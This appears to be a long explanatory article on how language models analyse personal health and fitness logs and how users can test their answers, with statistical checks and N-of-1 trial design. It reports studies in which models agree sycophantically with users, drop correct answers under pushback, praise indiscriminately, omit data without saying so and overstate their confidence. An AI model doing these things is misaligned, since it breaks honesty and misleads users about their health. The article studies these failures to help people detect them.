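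Google has released the Personal Health Agent's code and tests, along with the data for 50 WEAR-ME participants, so outside researchers could repeat the comparisons with different models or stricter marking. The results wouldn't show how often the Fitbit coach makes mistakes, because a consumer product has its own instructions and data connections, and Google can change its model at any time. To measure that, researchers would have to question the coach itself, using records for which they already know the answers.

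## Whether users notice errors

A lack of complaints about wrong sums doesn't show that the sums were right, and this applies to Google's trial Fitbit assistant. To find out whether people notice errors, researchers need to know which outputs are faulty and watch what users do with them. The study that comes closest to doing this used data on films and cars instead of personal logs.

### Twenty novices and 178 charts

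*Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people aged 18 to 30 with no training in data analysis and no experience of charting tools such as Excel. Each gave ChatGPT a table of films or cars and completed three tasks, such as showing an investor which film genres perform better. They had no time limit, and once satisfied with the result, they wrote down three to five insights and rated the experience. Three researchers then examined all 178 charts from the 60 sessions.

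The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws. The most common were missing units, unsuitable labels and truncated axes. One participant's charts averaged 2.4 flaws, yet that person called the result "very understandable, clear and easy to understand".

Many of these flaws were cosmetic, but 42 of the charts were unusable or nearly so. A truncated axis can also mislead. If someone slept 7 hours a night in May and 6.5 in June, a bar chart whose axis starts at 6 hours makes the May bar twice as tall, although the difference is only 7%.

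Some problems weren't visible in the chart. Two participants got line charts of film budgets and takings that looked almost identical except that the trends were opposite, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's films for one person and added them up for the other. The same could happen with a running log. If someone ran 10 km four times in March and 6 km eight times in April, their monthly total would rise from 40 to 48 km while their average run fell from 10 to 6 km. A user who sees only the chart of totals, or only the chart of averages, has no reason to suspect that the other would show the opposite trend.

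Participants rated their confidence in ChatGPT's output at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. Eight voiced doubts, including one who said it can "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong". But Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to check the data in all 60 sessions, and only two of those came from the eight doubters. Participants mostly checked by asking ChatGPT how it had done the calculation, so they still relied on its own account.

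ChatGPT didn't identify any of the 42 poor charts as faulty, though in 30 cases it suggested an optional improvement. When participants noticed a problem, they often couldn't fix it. Of 16 attempts to remove clutter, 11 failed.

Participants wrote down only 11 false insights, roughly 4% to 6% of the total if everyone recorded three to five per task. They copied none of these from ChatGPT. Ten came from charts with design problems, so participants usually went wrong by misreading a bad chart. They also had nothing at stake, and people may look more closely at a chart of their own sleep.

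The team sent the same opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose charts had fewer flaws. But in one case Claude described "the strong downward slope you see" beside an empty chart, an error anyone would notice. It also often left out data without mentioning it, and few users would notice a dozen missing rows.

### Runners who knew about the hill

People have an advantage in spotting errors about their own logs because they experienced the events recorded. In October 2024 the fitness platform Strava launched Athlete Intelligence, a generative AI feature for subscribers that automatically adds a short written summary to each workout and compares the workout with the previous 30 days. *Who Gets to Interpret the Workout?* (Shalawadi, Wester and colleagues, 2026) analysed discussion of the feature on Strava's Reddit forum over almost six months, covering 297 threads and 5,692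 comments by 2,611 people.

Many commenters knew something that made the summary look foolish:

| What Athlete Intelligence told the user | What the user knew |
|---|---|
| Their pace was down | They had run up a hill |
| Their ride was slower than their weekly average | They were on a mountain bike |
| They had crushed their pace | They were recovering from shoulder surgery |
| Their pace was a little slow | They had jokingly titled the workout as a ride on Tom Cruise's motorcycle |

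The statements about pace may all have been accurate. Users objected to the judgement that came with them, and Shalawadi and colleagues concluded that incorrect feedback wasn't the main cause of friction. Better use of the data would have solved part of the problem, since Strava already had the elevation of the uphill runs. The surgery would have been in its data only if the user had mentioned it.

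Users also complained that the summaries repeated what the charts already showed, treated each workout in isolation and praised everything. One had liked the praise at first, then realised it was "always going to be positive, regardless of how bad I am". That user needed many summaries to notice this, which a person who asks a chatbot about one workout wouldn't have.

These comments can't show what share of errors users catch. Reddit tends to attract dissatisfied people, as the researchers acknowledge, and users can't report errors they didn't notice, such as a wrong average.

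Shalawadi and colleagues suggest that AI is better suited to finding patterns across many workouts, while athletes interpret individual sessions themselves. This division of labour makes sense, but it gives the AI the part that users are least able to check, because runners can remember a hill in one session but not four weeks of heart rates. One user, who liked the four-week evaluation because it "helps me see things I wouldn't notice myself", would probably not notice a mistake in it either.

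### Advice that seems sensible

The 19 self-trackers whom Chopra and colleagues interviewed also tried a chatbot during the session. Four used the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, and the rest used Microsoft's Copilot, based on GPT-4. They had brought their own data, but only one tried to upload a log. The researchers had asked the first four not to. Most typed in a few figures or described their situation, so the sessions are better evidence of how people react to personal advice than of how chatbots analyse a full log.

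Participants noticed when the chatbot failed to use what they had given it. One man supplied all the numbers needed to calculate his body mass index and calorie needs, but the chatbot gave him formulas to complete himself. Another participant couldn't tell whether it "actually uses the numbers".

Participants questioned advice less when it sounded reasonable. Two said they would try a suggested change to their exercise or sleep without consulting a professional, because it seemed safe or made sense to them. Chopra and colleagues warn that such judgements may rest only on face validity, meaning that the advice looks right. Another participant ignored answers she "didn't really vibe with" and used the rest to "reaffirm the activities that I already do". If people accept only the answers they already agree with, they will miss errors that support their habits and reject corrections that conflict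 with those habits.

Some users wanted to check the chatbot's answers. One man said he would compare two or three data points with his own records if a chatbot gave him a correlation. This would catch a wholly invented dataset, but if one value in ten were wrong, checking three would miss every error 73% of the time. It also wouldn't test the correlation itself, which depends on the data from every day.

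Most of these participants were comfortable with technology, and some came from a self-tracking forum, so they were probably better prepared to find mistakes than most people.

People who encounter errors don't necessarily become less trusting. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false statements from language models in general use. Of the 187 who used such models, 68% said they had encountered false statements, and 49% said their trust was unchanged. One respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Anyone who has no correct answers to check against is in much the same position.

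### When the model agrees with the user

When people can't check a reply against a known answer, they tend to judge it by whether it fits what they already think. This is a poor check if the model based its reply on what they told it they think. Researchers use the term **sycophancy** for a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, the model changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. None of the sycophancy experiments described here used personal logs.

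*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which language models were much more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and first-person wording increased the effect. A user who writes "I always sleep badly after wine" may therefore get more agreement than one who asks "Is my sleep different after wine?", even if both attach the same log.

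Background information can have a similar effect, as *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports. A diary contains many of its writer's opinions about what makes them tired or unhappy, so it might also make a model more likely to agree with the writer, though that would need its own test.

ChatGPT similarly backed down when Fowler questioned his F, even though he had given it no new data. This was probably an improvement in his case, but ChatGPT might also back down and apologise when a user questions a correct warning.

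Such agreement is weak evidence that a user is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user's belief about their sleep has a 50% chance of being right, and that a model agrees with 90% of correct beliefs and 60% of incorrect ones. The model's agreement raises that chance only to 60%. If the model agreed with everything, the chance would stay at 50%. *SWAYed by False Premises* cites research with a similar result, in which agreement made people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

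People may also trust the model more because it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more confidence in the sycophantic model's capability, reliability and integrity.

But flattery can also reduce trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted a model less when it agreed with them in a very friendly manner, because they found it inauthentic or manipulative. Strava users reacted similarly to constant praise. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the effect depends on the task and on how the model expresses its agreement. Users may find it harder to spot quiet agreement with their theory about their sleep than exaggerated praise for a recovery walk.

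### Statements that fit almost anyone

People often rate a description more favourably when they think somebody wrote it for them, even if everyone gets the same text. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) dates its discovery to 1949 and warns that it could lead people to trust AI too much.

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) tested whether 238 people would believe fictitious predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly based on AI, astrology or a personality test. Participants found the AI predictions highly believable without any evidence that the system worked. Those who believed the astrological predictions more also tended to believe the AI ones more.

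More recent evidence comes from people in China who use language models to tell their fortunes. In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), about 34% of the posts studied expressed surprise that a prediction had matched reality, and many users treated such coincidences as validation. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) reports that some users found DeepSeek, a Chinese model, "scarily" accurate. It attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to people's tendency to notice what confirms their beliefs, but it didn't measure either. It also notes that people are more likely to post about successes than failures.

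Unlike a horoscope, a log analysis can contain real measurements, and these can make a general statement next to them seem personal. An invented example is the reply "You averaged 6.8 hours of sleep, and your energy dips when you take on too much." The sleep average could come only from this user's log, but the statement about energy would suit almost anyone. Users who recognise themselves in that statement still can't tell from it whether the model analysed their data correctly.

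Shaywitz argues that such accounts convince people because they are coherent and personal. This also makes it hard to notice when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since an unsupported cause can fill a gap in the story.

Advice that uses personal details may influence people more than their ratings of the assistant suggest. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, advice that used participants' context changed their decisions. It also raised their average rating of how much the AI had influenced them from 4.46 to 5.20, but didn't significantly change their ratings of the AI's quality, intelligence or trustworthiness.

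### When the user is wrong

A user who disagrees with an analysis may be wrong. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026) reports that continuous data often contradicted people's gut feelings. One participant, shocked by high heart-rate readings, said, "My judgment is quite wrong".

*AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables* (2025) describes Oura ring users who said the ring had improved their sleep and habits, although their recorded trends were flat. They may have wanted the ring to work, or it may have failed to detect a real change. Either way, a person's impression of their own sleep can't be treated as the correct answer when checking for errors.

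Some people value the analysis mainly as a reason to look at their data again. A participant in Chopra and colleagues' study read advice to increase activity gradually, compared it with her log and saw that she "obviously" hadn't done so. The advice was general but still useful, because she did the comparison herself.

The developers of a health assistant called HiMe tested it with nine people, who used it with their own devices for two months. According to *HiMe* (2026), participants said that its sleep and recovery reports brought them back to data they had overlooked. Comparing it with their earlier tools, they said it was more proactive and personal more often than they said it was more accurate. The group was small and self-selected, and the study doesn't establish that the reports were right.

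In *Designing KRIYA*, Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 students who tried a wellbeing companion with hypothetical data. The students found reflection supportive or pressuring depending on its emotional framing, and they trusted the system more when it was transparent.

### Harms that researchers and users have reported

Fowler was worried enough by his F to send the report to his doctor. A marathon runner who had narrowly missed a target time described Strava's cheerful summary as "salting the wound", and other users felt judged by a feature they hadn't asked for. Chopra and colleagues didn't see anyone consider advice that the researchers thought dangerous, but they watched each person for only one session, so they couldn't observe whether anyone later acted on bad advice.

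False reassurance is harder to find, because a person who wrongly believes that all is well has little reason to complain. The Strava user who got praise after surgery knew it was undeserved and so was not misled by it.

Wrong numbers can harm people even when no chatbot is involved. Shaywitz describes an experiment in which researchers gave Apple Watch wearers false information about their activity. Those told that they walked much less than they did felt worse, ate worse and developed higher blood pressure and heart rates, although the amount they walked barely changed. A program that counts missing days as zero would also understate how much people walk.

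## What published tests omit, and how to test an analysis of one person's log

Mirhosseini and Sefidgar reviewed eight benchmarks for language models and found that the scores cover only a narrow part of the work of analysing a personal record such as a sleep log. They categorised 27,801 questions from six of the benchmarks, since the other two haven't published their full question sets. In 99.5% of these questions, the model has to analyse data, for example by looking up a value, averaging a column or comparing two months. Only 0.2%, or roughly 55 questions, are about the quality of the data.

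### What the benchmarks leave out

The questions about data quality usually test only whether a model can detect problems. A model may have to count how many times a sensor disconnected, but no follow-up question tests whether it accounts for those gaps when it calculates an average.

People often ask vague questions and expect the model to find out what they mean. Four of the eight benchmarks have tests that other researchers can reuse on new models, but all four mark only a single reply, so they can't measure what a model does with the answer to a clarifying question. CGM Speak, a benchmark on glucose data, labelled questions that needed clarification "unanswerable". Some benchmark questions are also more technical than the ones people ask, with words such as "median" and "std".

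The benchmarks tend to assume that people record their data the same way throughout. Suppose someone rates their mood every evening for a month, with 20 days at 4 and 10 days at 2, then starts rating it only on bad days. The new ratings average 2, down from 3.3, although their moods haven't changed. A careful analyst would notice that the ratings had become less frequent and ask why. None of the eight benchmarks tests whether a model would do this.

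A few test questions make no sense, such as "How many days have I slept for 519 minutes or less today?" from PHIA's set. Today is one day, so the count can only be 0 or 1. The question probably came from one of PHIA's templates. The best reply would be to ask what the user meant, but PHIA's scoring would mark that wrong.

The review's search ended in June 2026, before Kodathala and colleagues tested models on records with missing days and duplicate devices. Their test fills part of the gap, but most of its records came from simulated people, and it can't show whether a model will notice that a particular user didn't wear their watch for a week.

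Even a benchmark with realistic questions would give only an average. A model that gets 90% of them right might be nearly perfect at lookups and poor at correlations, and the user may be asking about a correlation. The score also applies only to one combination of model, prompt and file format, which may differ from the one in a chat app. A good score is a reason to try a model, but it doesn't show that the model's answers about a particular log are right. To check that, the user has to test the model on the log itself.

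### A 90-day log

Suppose someone has recorded ten measures a day for 90 days: hours of sleep, bedtime, steps, minutes of exercise, resting heart rate, heart-rate variability, phone minutes, cups of coffee, alcoholic drinks, and mood from 1 to 10. They give the log to a language model and get the answer that their mood is better after they sleep longer, with a correlation of 0.25. The log is invented, but the six checks below would work on a real one.

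Several of these tests are small versions of a published method. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI coding agent answer yes-or-no questions about 11 research datasets on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). For each dataset, they ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on a copy with every column shuffled, which removed the relationships between columns.

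For five datasets, the agent's average answer was yes and clearly different from its answers on shuffled data. For the other six, a yes was not well supported, and the agent's average answer was rightly no for five of them. But every dataset had some runs that answered yes, so a person who ran the agent only once could have got a yes from any of the 11.

Few people will run 200 analyses of their own sleep. The smaller checks can expose common faults but will miss rare ones.

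### Check 1: work out 20 answers independently

The user chooses 20 questions with definite answers and works them out in a spreadsheet before asking the model. The questions should resemble those the user cares about, so someone interested in trends and comparisons shouldn't test only averages. This takes more work than comparing two or three data points, the check one participant in Chopra and colleagues' study had in mind.

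It helps to define the measures first, and especially to decide how to treat missing days. The user can then infer the cause of some errors from their size. If the log has sleep data for 84 of the 90 nights and the model's average is 84/90 of the one the user calculated, the model has probably counted the blank nights as zero.

If all 20 answers match, the model may still make mistakes fairly often. A model with an error rate of *e* gets 20 independent questions right with probability (1 − *e*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *e* is 13.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a quick approximation, in this case 15%. One mistake in the 20 answers raises the bound to about 22%. To get the bound below 5%, the model would need to answer at least 59 questions without a mistake.

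The bound applies only to questions like the ones tested. Twenty correct averages are weak evidence that the model can handle a correlation.

### Check 2: repeat and reword the question in new chats

Each repeat needs a new chat, with any memory of earlier conversations turned off, because a model that has access to its previous answer may just give it again.

Someone who runs the same analysis only a few times can easily miss that the model's answers vary. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, five runs will all give the same answer about 33% of the time, and ten runs will about 11% of the time. Rewolinski and colleagues found that five runs were enough to classify most of their datasets, but the three most ambiguous ones needed far more.

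Current models still vary on this kind of task. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four models simulated monthly investment returns and eight other series that might predict them. The models could run code and had to decide whether they could forecast the returns better than the historical average. Liu knew which datasets contained a real pattern.

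Each model analysed 40 of the datasets three times. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion all three times on 80% of the datasets with no pattern and 85% of those with one. GPT-6.1 Terra did so on 70% of each. Qwen3-32B, an open model, did so on 45% and 15%, compared with the 25% expected if each conclusion were a coin toss.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found even more disagreement when models had wider choices. They ran almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets, fixing the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate for each dataset. Independent runs often reached opposite conclusions. On data from an American election survey, the estimated effect ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which variables to adjust for. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid, but the rest still disagreed.

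Rewording a question can also show that it is ambiguous. In "Did I sleep worse last month?", "last month" could mean the last 30 days or the last calendar month, and "worse" could mean shorter or more broken sleep. If each wording gets the same answer every time but different wordings get different answers, the question is probably ambiguous and needs to be more exact. If the answer changes when the same wording is repeated, the model's method is unstable.

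### Check 3: plant a gap, a duplicate and a shuffled column

The user makes copies of the log, damages each in one known way, and asks an ordinary question without mentioning the damage.

To test how a model handles missing data, the tester deletes seven days of steps and asks for the total over a two-week period that includes them. A good reply includes the partial total and a note that the full total is unknown. To test how it handles duplicates, the tester copies ten days of rows and asks for the 90-day total. If the person averages 8,000 steps a day, a program that adds up the column will overstate the total by 80,000, or 11%. Exact copies are easier to spot than overlapping records from two devices with different counts, so a model that misses the copies will probably miss a real overlap too.

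For the third copy, the user puts the mood ratings in random order and asks what affects their mood. The average and range stay the same, but the ratings no longer belong to the right days. Any link the model finds between mood and sleep or coffee is a coincidence.

One false link isn't enough to show that the model is unreliable, because a pair of unrelated measures passes the usual 5% test one time in 20. This log has nine measures that could be linked to mood, so at least one will pass in about 37% of shuffled copies. But if the model confidently identifies an influence on mood in eight out of ten copies, its explanation of the real log deserves little trust.

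Rewolinski and colleagues found two causes for the agent's mistaken "yes" answers on shuffled data. In some cases the agent misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the one with the most favourable result.

*The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) tested whether language models would find rules in series of numbers, some of them random. On average, the models called the random series random in only about 13% of their explanations, but in 76% when the prompt allowed for that possibility. A user could therefore ask about the shuffled copy with and without the sentence "There may be no pattern" and, if the sentence helps, include it in questions about the real log too.

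### Check 4: lead the model in both directions

The same question can be worded neutrally ("Is my sleep different after coffee?"), confidently ("I'm sure coffee ruins my sleep") or doubtfully ("I don't think coffee affects my sleep"). The calculated figures and the conclusion should be the same each time. A change in the answer's tone matters less. Because answers vary even when the wording stays the same, each version needs several repeats.

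In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) separated changes in substance from changes in tone. They gave a language model fixed summaries of four invented studies, paired each summary with each of four instructions, and collected 30 replies to each combination. Another language model judged whether each reply interpreted the results correctly.

With neutral wording, the model misinterpreted none of the 30 summaries that showed a clear effect. When told to be as "brutally critical as possible" and look only for weaknesses, it misinterpreted 29 of 30, because its reasoning cast doubt on a sound result. Another summary described a study too small to settle its question. When told to search hard for anything meaningful, the model got all 30 wrong, compared with one under neutral wording. It rarely claimed an effect, but described the study as good evidence that there was none.

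The paper emphasises those two combinations, but in its results the critical instruction also led to errors in 70% of replies about the small study. Asking for a completely honest and objective assessment produced errors in at most 13% of replies to any summary. People who are tired of flattery may therefore get fewer errors by asking for honesty than by asking for harsh criticism.

Those instructions were much more forceful than most users' questions. Liu tested a milder version by adding one sentence about earlier research. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a real pattern in 61% of datasets when told that the research pointed to one, and in 32% when told that success was very unlikely. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 87% and 34%. The mix of datasets with and without a real pattern was the same in both conditions.

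Bertran and colleagues found only modest differences when they described a hypothesis as plausible or implausible. The gap was larger, at 34–66 percentage points, when they compared the sceptical prompt with one that openly encouraged searching for supporting results. Liu's and Bertran's findings may differ because Liu's sentence cited research, which an analyst could reasonably take into account. A user's hunch about coffee is much weaker evidence, so it should have little effect on the conclusion.

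### Check 5: score the model's confidence

The user asks the model to give a probability for each claim it makes that the user can check. These could include calculations from the log and predictions such as "You will average under seven hours of sleep next month".

The Brier score measures how good the probabilities are. For each claim, let *p* be the stated probability and let *y* be 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², so 0 is perfect and lower is better.

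Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to each of ten claims and six are right. Each correct claim adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the score, where lower is better, is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33. Assigning 60% to each claim would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.24. The model was so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had assigned 50% to every claim, which would have scored 0.25.

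The score rewards honesty because exaggeration costs points on average. If a claim has a true probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The model's stated probability affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. The second term depends on how uncertain the claims are, so scores are comparable only when the models answer the same questions.

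Ten claims are enough to reveal severe overconfidence. If claims a model made with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, six or fewer out of ten would be right only about 1% of the time. But ten claims are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If six are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Both calculations assume the claims are independent, so ten claims that all depend on the same misread column count as little more than one.

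Models differ widely on this measure. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. A human volunteer who judged their own knowledge well scored 0.105 with 70.5% of answers right, almost matching Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 82.7% right.

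Good calibration on quiz questions may not carry over to other tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it succeeded on 10%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

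Liu's task is closer to analysing a log, and the models were overconfident there too. When Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that its forecast would beat the historical average, it put the probability at 59% on average, but the forecast did so 41% of the time. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 66% and 35%. The models' probabilities were barely more informative than their yes-or-no answers.

Asking a model how stable its answer is doesn't replace Check 2. Rewolinski and colleagues had a supervising agent estimate how often repeating an analysis would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, the correlation between its estimates and the actual results was only 0.18.

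### Check 6: test the pattern on later days

The model found the link between sleep and mood by searching all 90 days, so those days can't test it fairly. The user should write down the exact claim, such as "Mood will be higher on days after longer sleep", and the calculation that will test it. They then collect data on new days and run that calculation once.

Language models produce more false positives when they can see the results while choosing how to analyse the data. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) tested 11 models on simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model tried different ways of adjusting the analysis over ten rounds and could see the result each time. Depending on the model, 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments produced a false positive, instead of the expected 5%. When the models had to commit to each analysis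 before seeing the next batch of data, the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%.

A user who doesn't want to wait could give the model only the first 60 days and test its claims on the last 30. This works only for strong patterns. If the true correlation is 0.25, a test on 30 independent days will detect it only about a quarter of the time, so a failed test wouldn't refute the claim. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the user would need about 120 days.

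The new correlation will often be weaker than the old one even if the pattern is real. The model highlighted sleep and mood because they were strongly correlated in the first 90 days, and luck probably made that correlation stronger.

### Forty-five chances to find something

Ten measures make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. If none of them are related, an average of 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 pairs will be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. The chance of at least one such result is about 90%, treating the pairs as independent. A model that also shifts one measure in each pair by up to three days in either direction makes 45 × 7 = 315 comparisons, and nearly 16 will be significant by chance on average.

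The standard calculation for a single correlation *r* over *n* days is

*t* = *r* × √((*n* − 2) ÷ (1 − *r*²)).

For a correlation of 0.25 over 90 days, *t* is 2.42. If the measures were unrelated, the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero (the p-value) would be about 0.02. That would be fair evidence if the user had asked about sleep and mood before anyone looked at the data, but it is weak evidence if the model chose this pair from 45.

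A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each pair's p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 45 = 0.0011. With 90 days of data, this requires a correlation of about 0.34. The user needs to know how many comparisons the model made, including any it didn't mention, so it is worth asking for the full list or reading the code.

Liu's results show that models don't reliably make such corrections unprompted. On 110 datasets with no pattern, the four models reported a pattern in 16% to 44% of cases, compared with 8% for a conventional test that corrected for multiple comparisons. In the datasets with the strongest patterns, the patterns were about as hard to detect as this log's correlation would be. They correspond to a correlation of 0.1, but over 700 months instead of 90 days.

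Liu then told three of the models to report success only if the result would pass a 5% test that took every attempt into account. False positives fell to between 0% and 3%, but the models also missed many more real patterns. Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%. A user can add a similar instruction to their question. A pattern reported under that instruction deserves more attention, but a reply of "no pattern" may mean only that the model has become very cautious.

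### Ninety days that count as 42

The p-value of 0.02 is also valid only if the days are independent of each other. In a real log, one day tends to resemble the next (autocorrelation), because a cold, a holiday or a busy project lasts for several days. Two measures that drift slowly can rise and fall together for weeks by coincidence.

In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) used brain scans to compare activity in one region of one person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's. Because the two people's brain activity was unrelated, about 5% of the correlations should have looked significant, but 35% did. Correcting for autocorrelation reduced the figure to 2.6%.

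A simpler correction, which Afyouni and colleagues trace to a 1935 paper by Bartlett, replaces the number of days with a smaller effective number:

effective days = *n*(1 − *ab*) ÷ (1 + *ab*).

Here *a* and *b* are the correlations between one day's value and the next day's for the two measures. A spreadsheet can calculate each by correlating a column with a copy of itself moved down one row. If both are 0.6, *ab* is 0.36 and the 90 days count as 90 × 0.64 ÷ 1.36, or about 42, independent days.

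The next step is to put 42 into the formula for *t*, as climate researchers do in *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall*. The correlation between sleep and mood stays at 0.25, but *t* falls to 1.64 and the p-value rises to about 0.11. The correlation no longer passes the 5% test, even if the user had chosen those two variables in advance.

The table shows how much the two problems matter together.

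| How the model found the pair | Effective days | Smallest correlation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance, independent days | 90 | 0.21 |
| Chosen in advance, autocorrelation of 0.6 | 42 | 0.30 |
| Picked from 45 pairs, independent days | 90 | 0.34 |
| Picked from 45 pairs, autocorrelation of 0.6 | 42 | 0.48 |

Bartlett's formula is only an approximation. It assumes that each day depends directly on only the day before, which isn't true of a measure with a weekly rhythm. For such measures, the analyst should compare weekends with weekends and workdays with workdays.

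Autocorrelation also affects two of the checks. New days in Check 6 will resemble one another as much as the old ones did, so the check needs about 260 days instead of 120. In Check 3, shuffling breaks up the runs of good and bad days, which makes coincidences rarer than in the real log. A harder version shifts the mood column down by, say, 40 days and moves the last 40 ratings to the top. This keeps the runs but puts each rating next to the wrong day's sleep. *WearableQA* used mismatched data from different people for much the same purpose.

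### Switching the cause on and off

A pattern that holds up on later days may still not be causal. For example, longer sleep and better mood may occur together because a day off can cause both. The user can test for a cause by running an experiment on themselves, called an N-of-1 trial. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) proposes using a model to suggest the hypothesis and, when uncertainty is high, an N-of-1 trial to test it.

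If the model claims that afternoon coffee shortens this person's sleep, they could test the claim over 48 days, divided into six pairs of four-day blocks. One block in each pair includes afternoon coffee and the other doesn't, and a coin toss determines which comes first. They ignore the first night of each block to let the previous block's effects wear off, then compare average sleep with and without coffee over the remaining 36 nights.

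If coffee makes no difference, each pair is equally likely to favour either condition. The probability that all six pairs favour the same one is then 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. Five out of six isn't enough, because a split at least that uneven happens by chance 22% of the time. With ten pairs, which take 80 days, nine out of ten would be enough.

The coin toss is important because people who choose their own coffee days will tend to drink it when they are tired or busy, and those days may differ in other ways. *Exploring human biology with N-of-1 clinical trials* also recommends hiding which condition is in force where possible. For example, a housemate could prepare regular or decaffeinated coffee without saying which it is. Hiding the condition matters most for mood ratings, because someone who expects to feel better without coffee may rate their mood higher.

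*Accommodating Serial Correlation and Sequential Design Elements in Personalized Studies* explains that the length of the blocks should depend on how quickly an effect begins and how long it lasts. Four-day blocks may be too short for coffee. If withdrawal makes someone tired for several days, they may sleep longer, but the gain could disappear if they gave up coffee permanently. In simulations in *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials*, effects carried over from one period to the next could increase false positives, especially in single-person trials.

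*N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* warns that even when the order is randomised, a trend or cycle unrelated to the treatment can mislead an analysis that ignores it. Comparing neighbouring blocks helps, since sleep has less time to drift over eight days than over 48. But a four-day block can contain a whole weekend while its partner contains none. Seven-day blocks would avoid this, though the experiment would then take 12 weeks.

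*Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Blood Glucose, Food Cravings, and Affect* reports a trial on a single person. It acknowledges that the researchers assumed, without checking, that the recovery periods had removed any carried-over effects. They recommended longer periods and more frequent measurements for a future study. Someone experimenting at home will face the same difficulties.

Many of the causes that models suggest can't be assigned by coin toss. A person can schedule coffee, exercise or a phone-free hour, but not a deadline, an infection or a noisy neighbour, and they shouldn't stop a prescribed medicine without consulting a doctor. The experiment also measures only an average effect, so even if it shows that coffee shortens a person's sleep by half an hour on average, it can't show that coffee made them sleep badly last Tuesday.
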